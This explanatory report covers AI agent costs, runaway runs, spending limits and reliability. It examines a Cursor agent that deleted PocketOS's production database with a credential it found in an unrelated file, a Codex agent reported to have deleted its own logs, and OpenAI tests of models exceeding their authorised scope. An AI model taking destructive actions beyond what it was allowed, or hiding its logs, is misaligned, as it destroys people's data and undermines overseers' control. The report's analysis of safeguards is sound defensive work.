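At API prices, a subscription of $20 a month would cover 26 such checks, or about 13 hours. The provider's own costs are presumably lower, and few conversations hold 120,000 tokens all month. ClawDocs puts the cost of active use without tuning at $300 to $750 a month. Even so, a customer who writes only a few messages a day can become a heavy user, because the checks continue while the customer sleeps.

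Flat prices also attract the customers who cost the provider the most. People whose agents run all day gain the most from connecting a subscription to an outside agent. If the provider raises everyone's price to cover that cost, people who only chat have a reason to leave.

Anthropic has responded by restricting the use of subscriptions with outside agents. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user writes that Anthropic bans customers who use a subscription with the agent. The user paid for API tokens instead and spent over $400 on Claude in a week. This is one customer's account, and Anthropic may have been less strict in practice. In April, OpenClaw's documentation still covered owners who logged in through an Anthropic account instead of an API key. Their agents ran one heartbeat an hour by default instead of two.

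GitHub instead changed its pricing, and on 1 June 2026 it began moving Copilot, its coding assistant, to credits based on the tokens a customer uses and each model's API price. Chat, command-line and agent features use credits, but ordinary code suggestions on paid plans do not. GitHub argued that the old plans had charged about the same for a short question as for a coding session lasting hours. The Decoder expects most large providers to adopt a similar mix of a basic subscription and usage charges.

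The change shows owners what idle checks cost. Under a flat price, 48 unnecessary runs a day cost them nothing extra, so they have little reason to shorten the context or write a better checklist. But they may now switch off checks that would have been useful, because nobody knows in advance which one will find a problem.

### Scheduled runs from the large providers

The providers now sell similar features themselves. OpenAI has scheduled automations for its Agents API, and Anthropic offers three kinds of scheduled work in Claude Code:

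| Option | Where it runs | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud task, earlier called a routine | Anthropic's servers | Work that has to run reliably, even with the user's computer off |
| Desktop task | The user's computer | Work that needs local files and tools |
| `/loop` | An open Claude Code session | Frequent checks while a session is in progress |

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, according to Anthropic, and their prompts wait until the agent finishes its current turn.

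A provider has reasons to prefer its own scheduler to an outside agent. It controls the scheduler's harness, so it can limit how often tasks run and how much history each one carries, and it can arrange the calls so that caching works. With OpenClaw, the agent's owner makes those decisions, but under a flat subscription the provider would pay for the resulting usage.

Other independent agents have also adopted the heartbeat. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a version in Hermes Agent with a similar marker for silence. Hermes Agent counts a check as used once the agent has started, even if the run then fails. Anthropic's scheduled tasks begin only after someone has created one, whereas OpenClaw's setup creates the half-hourly check automatically.

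## Two runaway runs and the limits meant to stop them

A runaway run keeps using tokens or paid services long after it has stopped being useful. OpenClaw's overnight checks were expensive, but they weren't runaway runs because each one ended by itself. An accounting agent described in 2026 spent about $50,000 in under an hour because it kept retrying a step that failed every time. A Codex user woke up to find 4% of their usage allowance left after about 360 subagents had each copied a long conversation. A limit that would have stopped the accounting agent within seconds might not have stopped the subagents at all.

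### The accounting agent

The first case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls and disrupted business transactions, although nobody had attacked it.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, based on Mandiant's report. Churchill runs Workloft, a small firm that operates its own agents. An unnamed global financial services company used the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger, and the agent could read and change the company's billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as empty), and the formatting tool that the agent called to handle the record failed. The agent then repeatedly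 tried to force a correction.

The run probably went something like this:

1. The agent reads the damaged record and calls the formatting tool.
2. The tool returns an error, which the harness adds to the context.
3. The model suggests another correction and makes another tool call.
4. The correction fails too, and the run goes back to step 2.

This is the ordinary agent loop, and retrying after an error is often the right thing to do. It works when the error message helps the model correct its request, as with the rejected departure date. The accounting agent apparently got no such help, and if the correct value was missing from the ledger, reformatting could not have supplied it.

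The model kept requesting tools, and the harness evidently had no limit or one that was far too high. It also lacked a stop condition for repeated failure, which takes only a few lines of ordinary code:

```
if the tool call failed:
    failures[record] = failures[record] + 1
    if failures[record] == 3:
        set the record aside for a person
        continue with the next record
```

Under this principle, which Churchill calls failing closed, an agent that can't resolve an error stops and hands the problem to a person. The rule above limits each bad record to three calls, but the run also needs an overall limit. If the formatting tool had been broken for every record, a ledger of 5,000 records would still have produced 15,000 failed calls.

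### More than one loop at a time?

The reported figures don't quite fit a single agent that waits for each reply. The average call cost

$50,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ $3.33

and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute, or more than four a second. At $5 per million input tokens, the normal price of Claude Opus early in 2026, $3.33 pays for about 670,000 tokens. A model needs a while to process that much text. If each call took ten seconds, about 42 calls must have been in progress at any moment.

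The agent may have started many attempts in parallel, which would fit Churchill's description of the loop as "recursive", or many of the calls may have gone to other paid cloud services instead of a language model. Neither Churchill nor Help Net Security says which happened. The difference affects which limits would have worked, because a counter inside one loop doesn't count what happens in another.

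Churchill blames the disrupted transactions on the agent's permission to change live data. He argues that the agent needed to read the ledger and, at most, propose corrections for someone else to apply. That is good advice, but the number of requests could also have slowed the databases, and read-only access wouldn't have prevented that.

He also argues that adversarial testing could not have found the fault, since there was no adversary. But an ordinary test with a damaged record and a broken tool probably would have found it.

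### Subagents that copied a long history

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) relays a Codex user's account of a July 2026 run in which one request to check a user interface led to 826 child tasks, at an estimated cost of $78,000. The agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs, so the account and the estimate are hard to verify.

A smaller case is easier to analyse because the user compared it with a run of the same setup on another machine. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes how the user left Codex to coordinate work overnight in an old session with a long history. The user's wife had run the setup on her own machine in a new session. The old session started 360 subagents and the new one 352, but the old session used 2.6 times as many tokens.

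The eight additional subagents explain almost none of this. Per subagent, the ratio is still

2.6 × 352 ÷ 360 ≈ 2.54

Another user had Codex look through its own source code for the cause. It found that a new subagent inherits its parent's whole conversation by default, except for items such as reasoning and tool calls. The parent has to ask if it wants the subagent to get a shorter history. In a new session there is little to inherit, so the default does less harm.

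The inherited history needn't have been very long. Suppose that a subagent's own context averages *w* tokens per call and the inherited history adds *h*. If usage is proportional to the tokens read, and the subagents in the new session inherited almost nothing, then

(*w* + *h*) ÷ *w* = 2.54

and *h* is about 1.54 times *w*. A subagent with an average context of 30,000 tokens of its own would have carried about 46,000 inherited ones. If each of the 360 subagents made 20 calls, the inherited text alone would come to

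360 × 20 × 46,000 ≈ 331 million tokens

This is one comparison from one night, without published logs, and the two machines may have had different workloads. The user also writes that the other machine used half as much, which would make the ratio 2, not 2.6. The mechanism is more certain than the size of the effect, because anyone can check the default in Codex's open-source code.

Both machines started about 350 subagents, compared with the two or three in most of OpenAI's examples. Someone replying in the thread suggested that this happened because the user had chosen "Ultra", a reasoning setting that makes the main agent delegate on its own initiative. Subagents can inherit this setting and start more subagents, with no fixed limit on the total. Another user in the thread counted roughly 120 subagents in one session.

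### Repetition and multiplication

The accounting agent's costs grew because it kept retrying. Its total cost was the number of attempts times the price of each, and all the spending after the first few attempts was wasted.

In the Codex run, the costs grew through multiplication. If *N* subagents make *k* calls each, they read

*N* × *k* × (*w* + *h*)

tokens in total. Each factor can look normal while the product is enormous. Twenty calls is a modest run, and a history of 46,000 tokens is common in a coding session. Every subagent may also have completed its task correctly.

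The accounting agent's log would show the same failure thousands of times, which a simple program can detect, but a Codex subagent's log would show nothing wrong. The user noticed the problem only because a second machine had done similar work for less.

Rate limits have the same weakness. According to Cross, the security company Forcepoint warns that one request can set off hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a rate limit.

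### Which limits would have worked

The table applies some plausible settings to both runs. It assumes that the accounting agent spent its money evenly over an hour, or $833 a minute. For the Codex run, it treats the new session's use as normal and assumes that every subagent uses the same amount.

| Limit | Accounting agent | Codex subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls per agent | Stops after 12 seconds and $167 | Never stops if each subagent makes fewer than 50 calls |
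| Three failures on the same record | Stops after about a second and $10 | Never stops |
| 10 minutes per agent | Stops after $8,300 | Never stops if each subagent finishes in time |
| 60 minutes per agent | Never stops | Never stops if each subagent finishes in time |
| One budget for all agents in the run | With $500, stops after 36 seconds | With twice the normal use, stops after about 277 subagents |
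| Hard cap at the provider | With $5,000, stops after 6 minutes | Stops when the allowance is used up |
| Alert | At $1,000, fires after 72 seconds but stops nothing | Fires while the user is asleep |

**Step limits** are the simplest protection against repetition, but their effect depends on what the harness counts. If the accounting agent's loop kept starting new runs, the step count would have restarted at zero each time. In the Codex case, a limit of 50 calls per agent would have allowed the 360 agents to make 18,000 calls in total. A shared limit for the whole tree of agents would prevent this, but developers who use OpenAI's multi-agent feature have to build one themselves.

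**Duplicate-call detection** compares each tool call with earlier ones and stops the run when they repeat. Checking only for identical calls can miss an agent that is guessing, because it may try "0", then "0.00", then "unknown". Counting failures per record, as in the code above, catches these variations. It is also better to look for repeated errors than repeated calls because some repetition is legitimate. An agent that checks every minute whether a test has finished makes the same call each time, but the call succeeds.

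**Time limits** are a poor substitute for spending limits because agents can work in parallel. OpenClaw's default limit of 60 minutes for background runs would have let the accounting agent spend the whole $50,000. Time limits still help when a tool never returns a result.

Limiting how many subagents run at once makes it easier to estimate cost from elapsed time. A reply in the forum thread recommends a maximum of two. If each subagent needs four minutes, two at a time can complete 240 in an eight-hour night, so the user would have woken up before all 360 finished. The limit gives a person more time to notice a runaway run, but it doesn't reduce the total by itself.

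### A budget for the whole tree

Apart from the provider's cap, a shared token budget is the only limit in the table that can stop both runs. Giving each agent its own budget doesn't limit total spending when the number of agents multiplies, since 360 subagents with $10 each can spend $3,600.

The harness keeps one running total for the main agent and all its subagents. Before each call, it estimates the highest possible cost and reserves that amount. If too little is left, it blocks the call. When the call ends, it releases the unused part of the reserved amount.

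Without the reservation, several agents could check the total at the same moment, each find enough money left, and together exceed the budget. With 42 calls in progress at $3.33 each, the accounting agent could have overspent by about $140. That is small next to $50,000, but with a budget of $100 it would bring total spending to more than twice the limit.

The harder question is how large the budget should be. These are the points at which different budgets would have stopped the Codex run:

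| Budget, compared with normal use | Stops the run after |
|---|---|
| The same | 138 subagents |
| Twice as much | 277 subagents |
| Three times as much | Never |

Bai and colleagues found twofold differences between repeated runs, so a budget equal to normal use would stop many healthy runs. A more generous budget would have let the Codex run finish, because its excess was close to ordinary variation.

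Giving each subagent less history is better because it addresses the cause. The reply in the forum thread suggests instructing Codex to pass on no history by default, and only a few recent exchanges when a subagent needs them. According to the reply, no setting changes how much history is passed on by default, so this relies on an instruction that the model may ignore. The settings that Codex enforces are blunter. They limit the number of simultaneous subagents or turn subagents off.

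The accounting agent is a much easier case. Suppose resolving an anomaly normally takes 20 calls and costs $67. A budget of ten times that amount would have stopped the run after 200 calls, or 48 seconds. The agent spent about 750 times the normal amount.

### Caps at the provider, and alerts

A provider's hard cap works even if the developer's harness is broken, because the provider refuses further calls. But the cap usually applies to a whole project or organisation, so one runaway agent can use it up and block all the other agents there. It also covers only that provider's charges. If the accounting agent was calling several paid services, it would have needed a cap at each one, and an agent that pays from its own wallet needs a limit there too.

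Subscriptions often have a hard cap. Unless the Codex user had agreed to pay for extra usage, the run could at worst use up the allowance until the next reset. The accounting agent paid for each call and had no such protection.

Customers also have to check that their spending cap will actually limit charges. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time — even Google* (2026) describes the case of Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney who believed he had set a spending cap of $250 with Google. After attackers compromised his account, he woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google's automated systems had moved him to a higher billing tier because of his account history, and these upgrades could raise a customer's ceiling to as much as $100,000 without explicit consent. Google refunded the charges after The Register reported on them. Attackers caused these charges, but the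 cap would have failed in the same way with a runaway agent.

How well a spending alert works depends on how quickly the billing data arrives and whether anyone is there to respond. Churchill dismisses alerts because a run like the accounting agent's is over by the time one fires, which is true if the charges appear hours later. With live data, an alert set at $1,000 would have fired after 72 seconds. If someone had then taken 15 minutes to stop the agent, the bill would have been about $13,500, nearly three-quarters less than it was. An alert would have done little for the Codex user, who was asleep.

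The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which can signal prompt injection or an attempt to overload a service. Such an alert might have caught the Codex problem, because copied history adds a lot of input and hardly any output. It could easily have missed the accounting agent if each retry looked much like the one before.

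### How common runaway runs are

In November 2026 the consultancy Cognizant published *The fastest way to scale AI agents is to make their costs*, a survey of people who manage technology spending at large companies in the United States, Britain and India. In it, 97% of organisations reported that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity. This is less alarming than it sounds, because costs vary so much between runs that almost any company that uses agents regularly will have had such a session.

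Of the companies surveyed, 36% reported a runaway session that materially affected their budget or operations. Only 32% had automatic breakers for loops and retries, the least common safeguard in the survey. Such a breaker would probably have stopped the accounting agent at its third failure. Cognizant sells help with such problems, and the companies judged for themselves what counted as material.

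More organisations can trace their AI costs than can control them. TechRadar's *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?* reports on a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Among the organisations that Splunk considers leaders in monitoring, 91% said they could trace AI costs to particular agents, models and tasks, compared with 69% of the others. Yet 55% of all organisations surveyed said they couldn't control their AI costs effectively. Tracing costs to an agent helps a company set limits for later runs, but it doesn't stop a run already in progress.

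### Limits on employees

Many companies cap AI spending per employee rather than per run. In April 2026 Uber said it had used up its annual AI budget in four months. It now allows each employee $1,500 in tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*.

This was a sharp change from the period when companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Meta had an internal leaderboard that gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend". Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon rewarded employees for using tokens, regardless of what the tokens produced, so an employee whose agent got stuck in a loop would have moved up the ranking. Both companies have since scrapped them.

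A monthly limit prevents a $50,000 bill, but a run at the accounting agent's rate would still use up the $1,500 allowance in 108 seconds, leaving the employee with nothing for the rest of the month. Adding a daily limit of $150 would preserve nine-tenths of the allowance. The employee would lose one day of use, and someone could look into the cause before the next day.

Limits on individual employees can also miss the agents that most need limits. The accounting agent worked for the whole company, so its usage may not have counted towards any employee's allowance. An agent that runs on a schedule needs its own budget and a named person who receives its alerts.

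Churchill's firm gives each task a token and cost budget and requires each job to end as shipped, blocked or killed. The "blocked" category is useful because it lets an agent give up on a problem such as a damaged record instead of endlessly retrying.

### The case against caps

Caps can waste money as well as save it. If a run has used $9 of a $10 budget and needs another $2, stopping it saves $2 but may throw away $9 worth of work. The $9 is gone either way, so the decision should depend on the remaining cost and the expected benefit. If the run has a 50% chance of producing work worth $200, spending the extra $2 is clearly right.

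A harness doesn't usually have these numbers, and agents are bad at recognising hopeless tasks. A reasonable compromise is to pause the run at the limit, save its state and let a person decide whether to continue. An overnight run may then sit idle for several hours.

A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. If an agent has to change two related ledger entries, stopping it after the first may be worse than letting it make one more call. The harness should therefore stop the agent between complete operations, or have it prepare all its changes and apply them together.

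Equal limits don't account for differences in the value of people's work. Rachel Laycock of the consultancy Thoughtworks says companies often give the most tokens to their core business, such as the engineers at a technology firm, Mint reports. Cross writes that the median OpenAI researcher's token use reached more than $600 a day in August 2026. At $600 a day, Uber's monthly allowance for one tool would last two and a half days. OpenAI doesn't pay the list price for its own models, but the figure shows how restrictive a uniform cap could be for people who get a lot of value from agents.

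An attacker can also exploit a shared cap by making a company's agents work longer until they use it up, which stops the company's legitimate work. The company then loses less money than it would without a cap, but more working time.

These are good arguments against tight budgets, but weak ones against a loose limit meant only to stop runaway runs. A limit of ten times the normal cost would rarely interrupt useful work, and it would have prevented almost 99% of the accounting agent's bill. Companies that also want to reduce ordinary spending can often save more by changing models. Aran Khanna of Archera.ai, which helps companies lower their cloud costs, told Mint that Anthropic's Sonnet can in some cases cost a twentieth as much as its more capable Opus.

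Another option is to make the vendor pay for failed runs. Intercom, which sells customer service software, charges customers only for queries its support agent resolves. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, the cost falls on Intercom, which is also the company that can change the harness.

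## A deleted production database and the reliability of long runs

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database with a single call, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A limit on calls or spending would not have prevented this. The company got its data back a few days later.

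### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted before the recovery. The company was using Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent, and had chosen Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, not the production environment, which customers use.

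Partway through, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match. Instead of asking what to do, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API key, which Railway calls a token. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses. The agent sent it to Railway's API with this instruction:

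```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too. The most recent remaining copy Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

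Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the company's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The data probably came from one of these copies.

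Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards against destructive commands that did not stop this one, and blamed Railway for its tokens, API and backups. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's website had not made clear how much access a new token would have, but pointed out that narrower tokens were available. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the rules it broke and saying it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the history in its context, and a question that implies blame makes an admission more likely. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the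 chatbot itself. The token and the deletion call are better supported, since Railway's account confirms both.

### The model's error and the permissions behind it

The model deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential meant for another purpose, and apparently without checking which environment the volume belonged to. These were serious errors of judgement, but they could do damage only because of earlier choices by PocketOS and Railway. The table shows what a single change would probably have done.

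| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent asks before deleting anything | No deletion |
| The token allows only changes to web addresses | Railway refuses the call |
| The token works only in staging | Railway refuses the call if the volume belongs to production |
| The agent can't read files outside its task | The agent doesn't find this token |
| Railway waits 48 hours before erasing the data | An interruption of service, but no lost data |
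| Railway keeps its backups elsewhere | PocketOS loses only what has changed since the last backup |

Only the first change depends on the model. The others would also have protected PocketOS from a tired employee or a faulty script.

The same call had already caused a loss eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer called antjanlaban reported having two volumes and deleting the wrong one, which held production data. The customer described this as their own mistake and did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. So Railway knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident.

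Better models have not eliminated this kind of error. In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test system and destroyed a database (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). This time, backups restored only part of the data.

Training may still make such errors much rarer. Laboratories' own agents also reached real outside systems without authorisation in 2026, and OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, a result of zero can't rule out a low failure rate. A model that passes all 300 test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, which is a lot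 for a company that starts hundreds of runs a day.

### Small errors over many steps

Incidents like these don't show how often agents fail, because the reports leave out all the runs that went well. A simple model gives a first idea. Suppose that a run has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all of them do is

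*p*^*n*

With 99% reliability per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

When errors are rare, *p*^*n* is close to *e*^(−*n*(1 − *p*)), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on *n*(1 − *p*), the expected number of errors in the run. A run ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate to have the same chance of success.

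Real agents can do better than this because many errors aren't final. A test fails or a tool returns an error message, and the agent tries something else. If the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, each step leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If each step is 99% reliable and the agent repairs nine out of ten errors, this probability is 0.1%, and the run of 100 steps again succeeds 90% of the time. Learning to catch and repair mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. But this works only for mistakes that the agent can undo, and PocketOS's agent could not restore the volume.

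The assumption of independence is also wrong, in ways that can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. If half of all tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and the other half have 98% reliability per step, the average is still 99%. Yet the average success rate over 100 steps is

(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 57%

instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway.

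Errors within a run can also share a cause, which makes correction less effective. An agent that mistakes production for staging will make several bad decisions as a result, and if it reviews its plan under the same assumption, the plan will look fine. The estimate of nine repairs out of ten would then be much too high, at least for the errors that matter most. An outside check, such as a server that refuses the call, doesn't depend on the agent's assumption.

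### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to succeed on every request, not just on most of them. If each run succeeds 70% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in eight runs is

0.7⁸ ≈ 6%

Researchers call this measure pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. The more common measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one does, and for the same agent it is

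1 − 0.3⁸ ≈ 99.99%

Both numbers describe the same agent. A programmer can rely on the second number if tests identify the one good fix among eight, but the seven other attempts don't help a customer who received the wrong refund.

The 6% figure holds only if the agent has the same 70% chance of success on every task. If it always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its average is still 70%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a randomly chosen task rises from 6% to 70%, and retrying a failed task is pointless.

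Agents seem to fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only 1.6% of tasks would have had six successes. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models can handle longer tasks, but an average success rate probably still covers a similar mixture of reliable, unreliable and failed tasks.

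A developer can find out which kind of task they have by running it repeatedly, though this takes many runs. An agent that succeeds 69% of the time will still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable on a task, a developer needs about 300 runs without a failure.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured several kinds of reliability separately from accuracy. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used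 only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results, and had a language model check the records for broken rules. They grouped their twelve measures into four dimensions:

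| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Outcomes varied for all models, and costs varied widely |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and rewording | Failures and formats did little harm; rewording hurt some models considerably |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA the agents did not get noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones |
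| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | Recent models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and don't always use the same one.

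Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built their score. They calculate the consistency of a task's outcomes as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in three runs out of five has become more useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.04. The overall score also includes resistance to tool failures and new formats, where most models were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve.

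The finding that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before doesn't depend on the overall score, but it comes from two benchmarks, each run with one harness. A different harness could give different results.

The faults injected to test robustness included authentication errors, much like the credential mismatch that the PocketOS agent encountered. The robustness measure counts only whether the agent still completes the task, so an agent that gets past such an error by using someone else's key could score well. Only the safety measure could capture that behaviour.

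Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point and adds recoverability as a measure for systems that act on the outside world. Measuring recoverability seems right for databases, because PocketOS's final losses depended on Railway's off-site copies, which no test of the model alone would have measured.

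### How long a task can be at 50% and at 80%

METR measures reliability by task length. It establishes how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an agent's results to predict the chance of success on a task of any given length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both express a task's difficulty as the time a person needs, not the time the agent works.

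The February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. Reducing the failure rate from one in two to one in five would therefore require giving the agent tasks about fourteen times shorter. Even then, it would fail too often to work unattended on a live database.

The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the two horizons come from the same curve. METR (2026) explained in January that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can become flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not got worse at anything.

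The 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The best models had begun to solve nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show where they fail. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has never published a 99% horizon, because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

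*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The measurements include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A week is presumably the 50% horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, so a company could safely delegate only much shorter tasks without supervision. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered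 none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful.

Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By this measure, the 50% horizon in October was at most a few hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

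The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overestimates what agents can do in practice. He is right that the chart shouldn't be read as a forecast for ordinary office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge. But success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so agents are also improving quickly at real work, from a lower starting point.

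### Narrower credentials

Even good agents will sometimes make a destructive mistake, so developers have to limit the damage. The most direct way is to give the agent a credential with few permissions. The token at PocketOS had access to the whole account, but Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or to a single environment in one project. It also supports OAuth, which lets a user grant an application specific permissions.

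Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab's list of narrower tokens shows that this was an exaggeration, but Crane was partly right. The three kinds of token restrict where holders can act, but apparently not what they can do there. A project token created for managing web addresses could presumably still delete that project's volumes. Crane wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by operation as well. Such a token would have been the natural choice for a task as narrow as changing a web address.

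However, the agent used a credential it found on the machine, not one it had been given for the task. It therefore had the permissions of every key it could read, and narrowing the intended credential would have changed nothing while the other one remained in a file. Developers can reduce this risk by running agents in an environment that contains no other keys, or by using keys that expire quickly. Railway's MCP server, for example, has the user log in through a browser and leaves no token on disk.

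An agent can misuse an approved tool if it misunderstands the situation, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" because this server offers only a fixed set of tools. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer called johanstivenrengifo reports that the agent built into Railway's product deleted the database and its disk after the customer asked it to analyse a connection error. Nobody has confirmed this report, and Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent submits destructive changes for review. If the report is accurate, that safeguard either came later or failed.

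### Confirmation before irreversible acts

PocketOS had told its agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. Such an instruction makes a mistake less likely, but it can't stop a call that the model makes anyway. Crane therefore argues that the service receiving the call should enforce the rule.

He suggests several forms of confirmation, including typing the name of the volume, a text message or an email. Typing the name works for people because they may notice it as they type, but an agent can supply the name as easily as any other text. Only confirmation through a channel the agent can't use ensures that a person has seen the request. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox, for example, could approve its own request by email.

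The content of the request matters too. If PocketOS's agent had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, a person might well have agreed, because the request would have included the agent's mistaken belief. Railway's servers could instead have supplied the facts, such as that the volume belonged to production, a running service was using it, and deleting it would also delete its backups.

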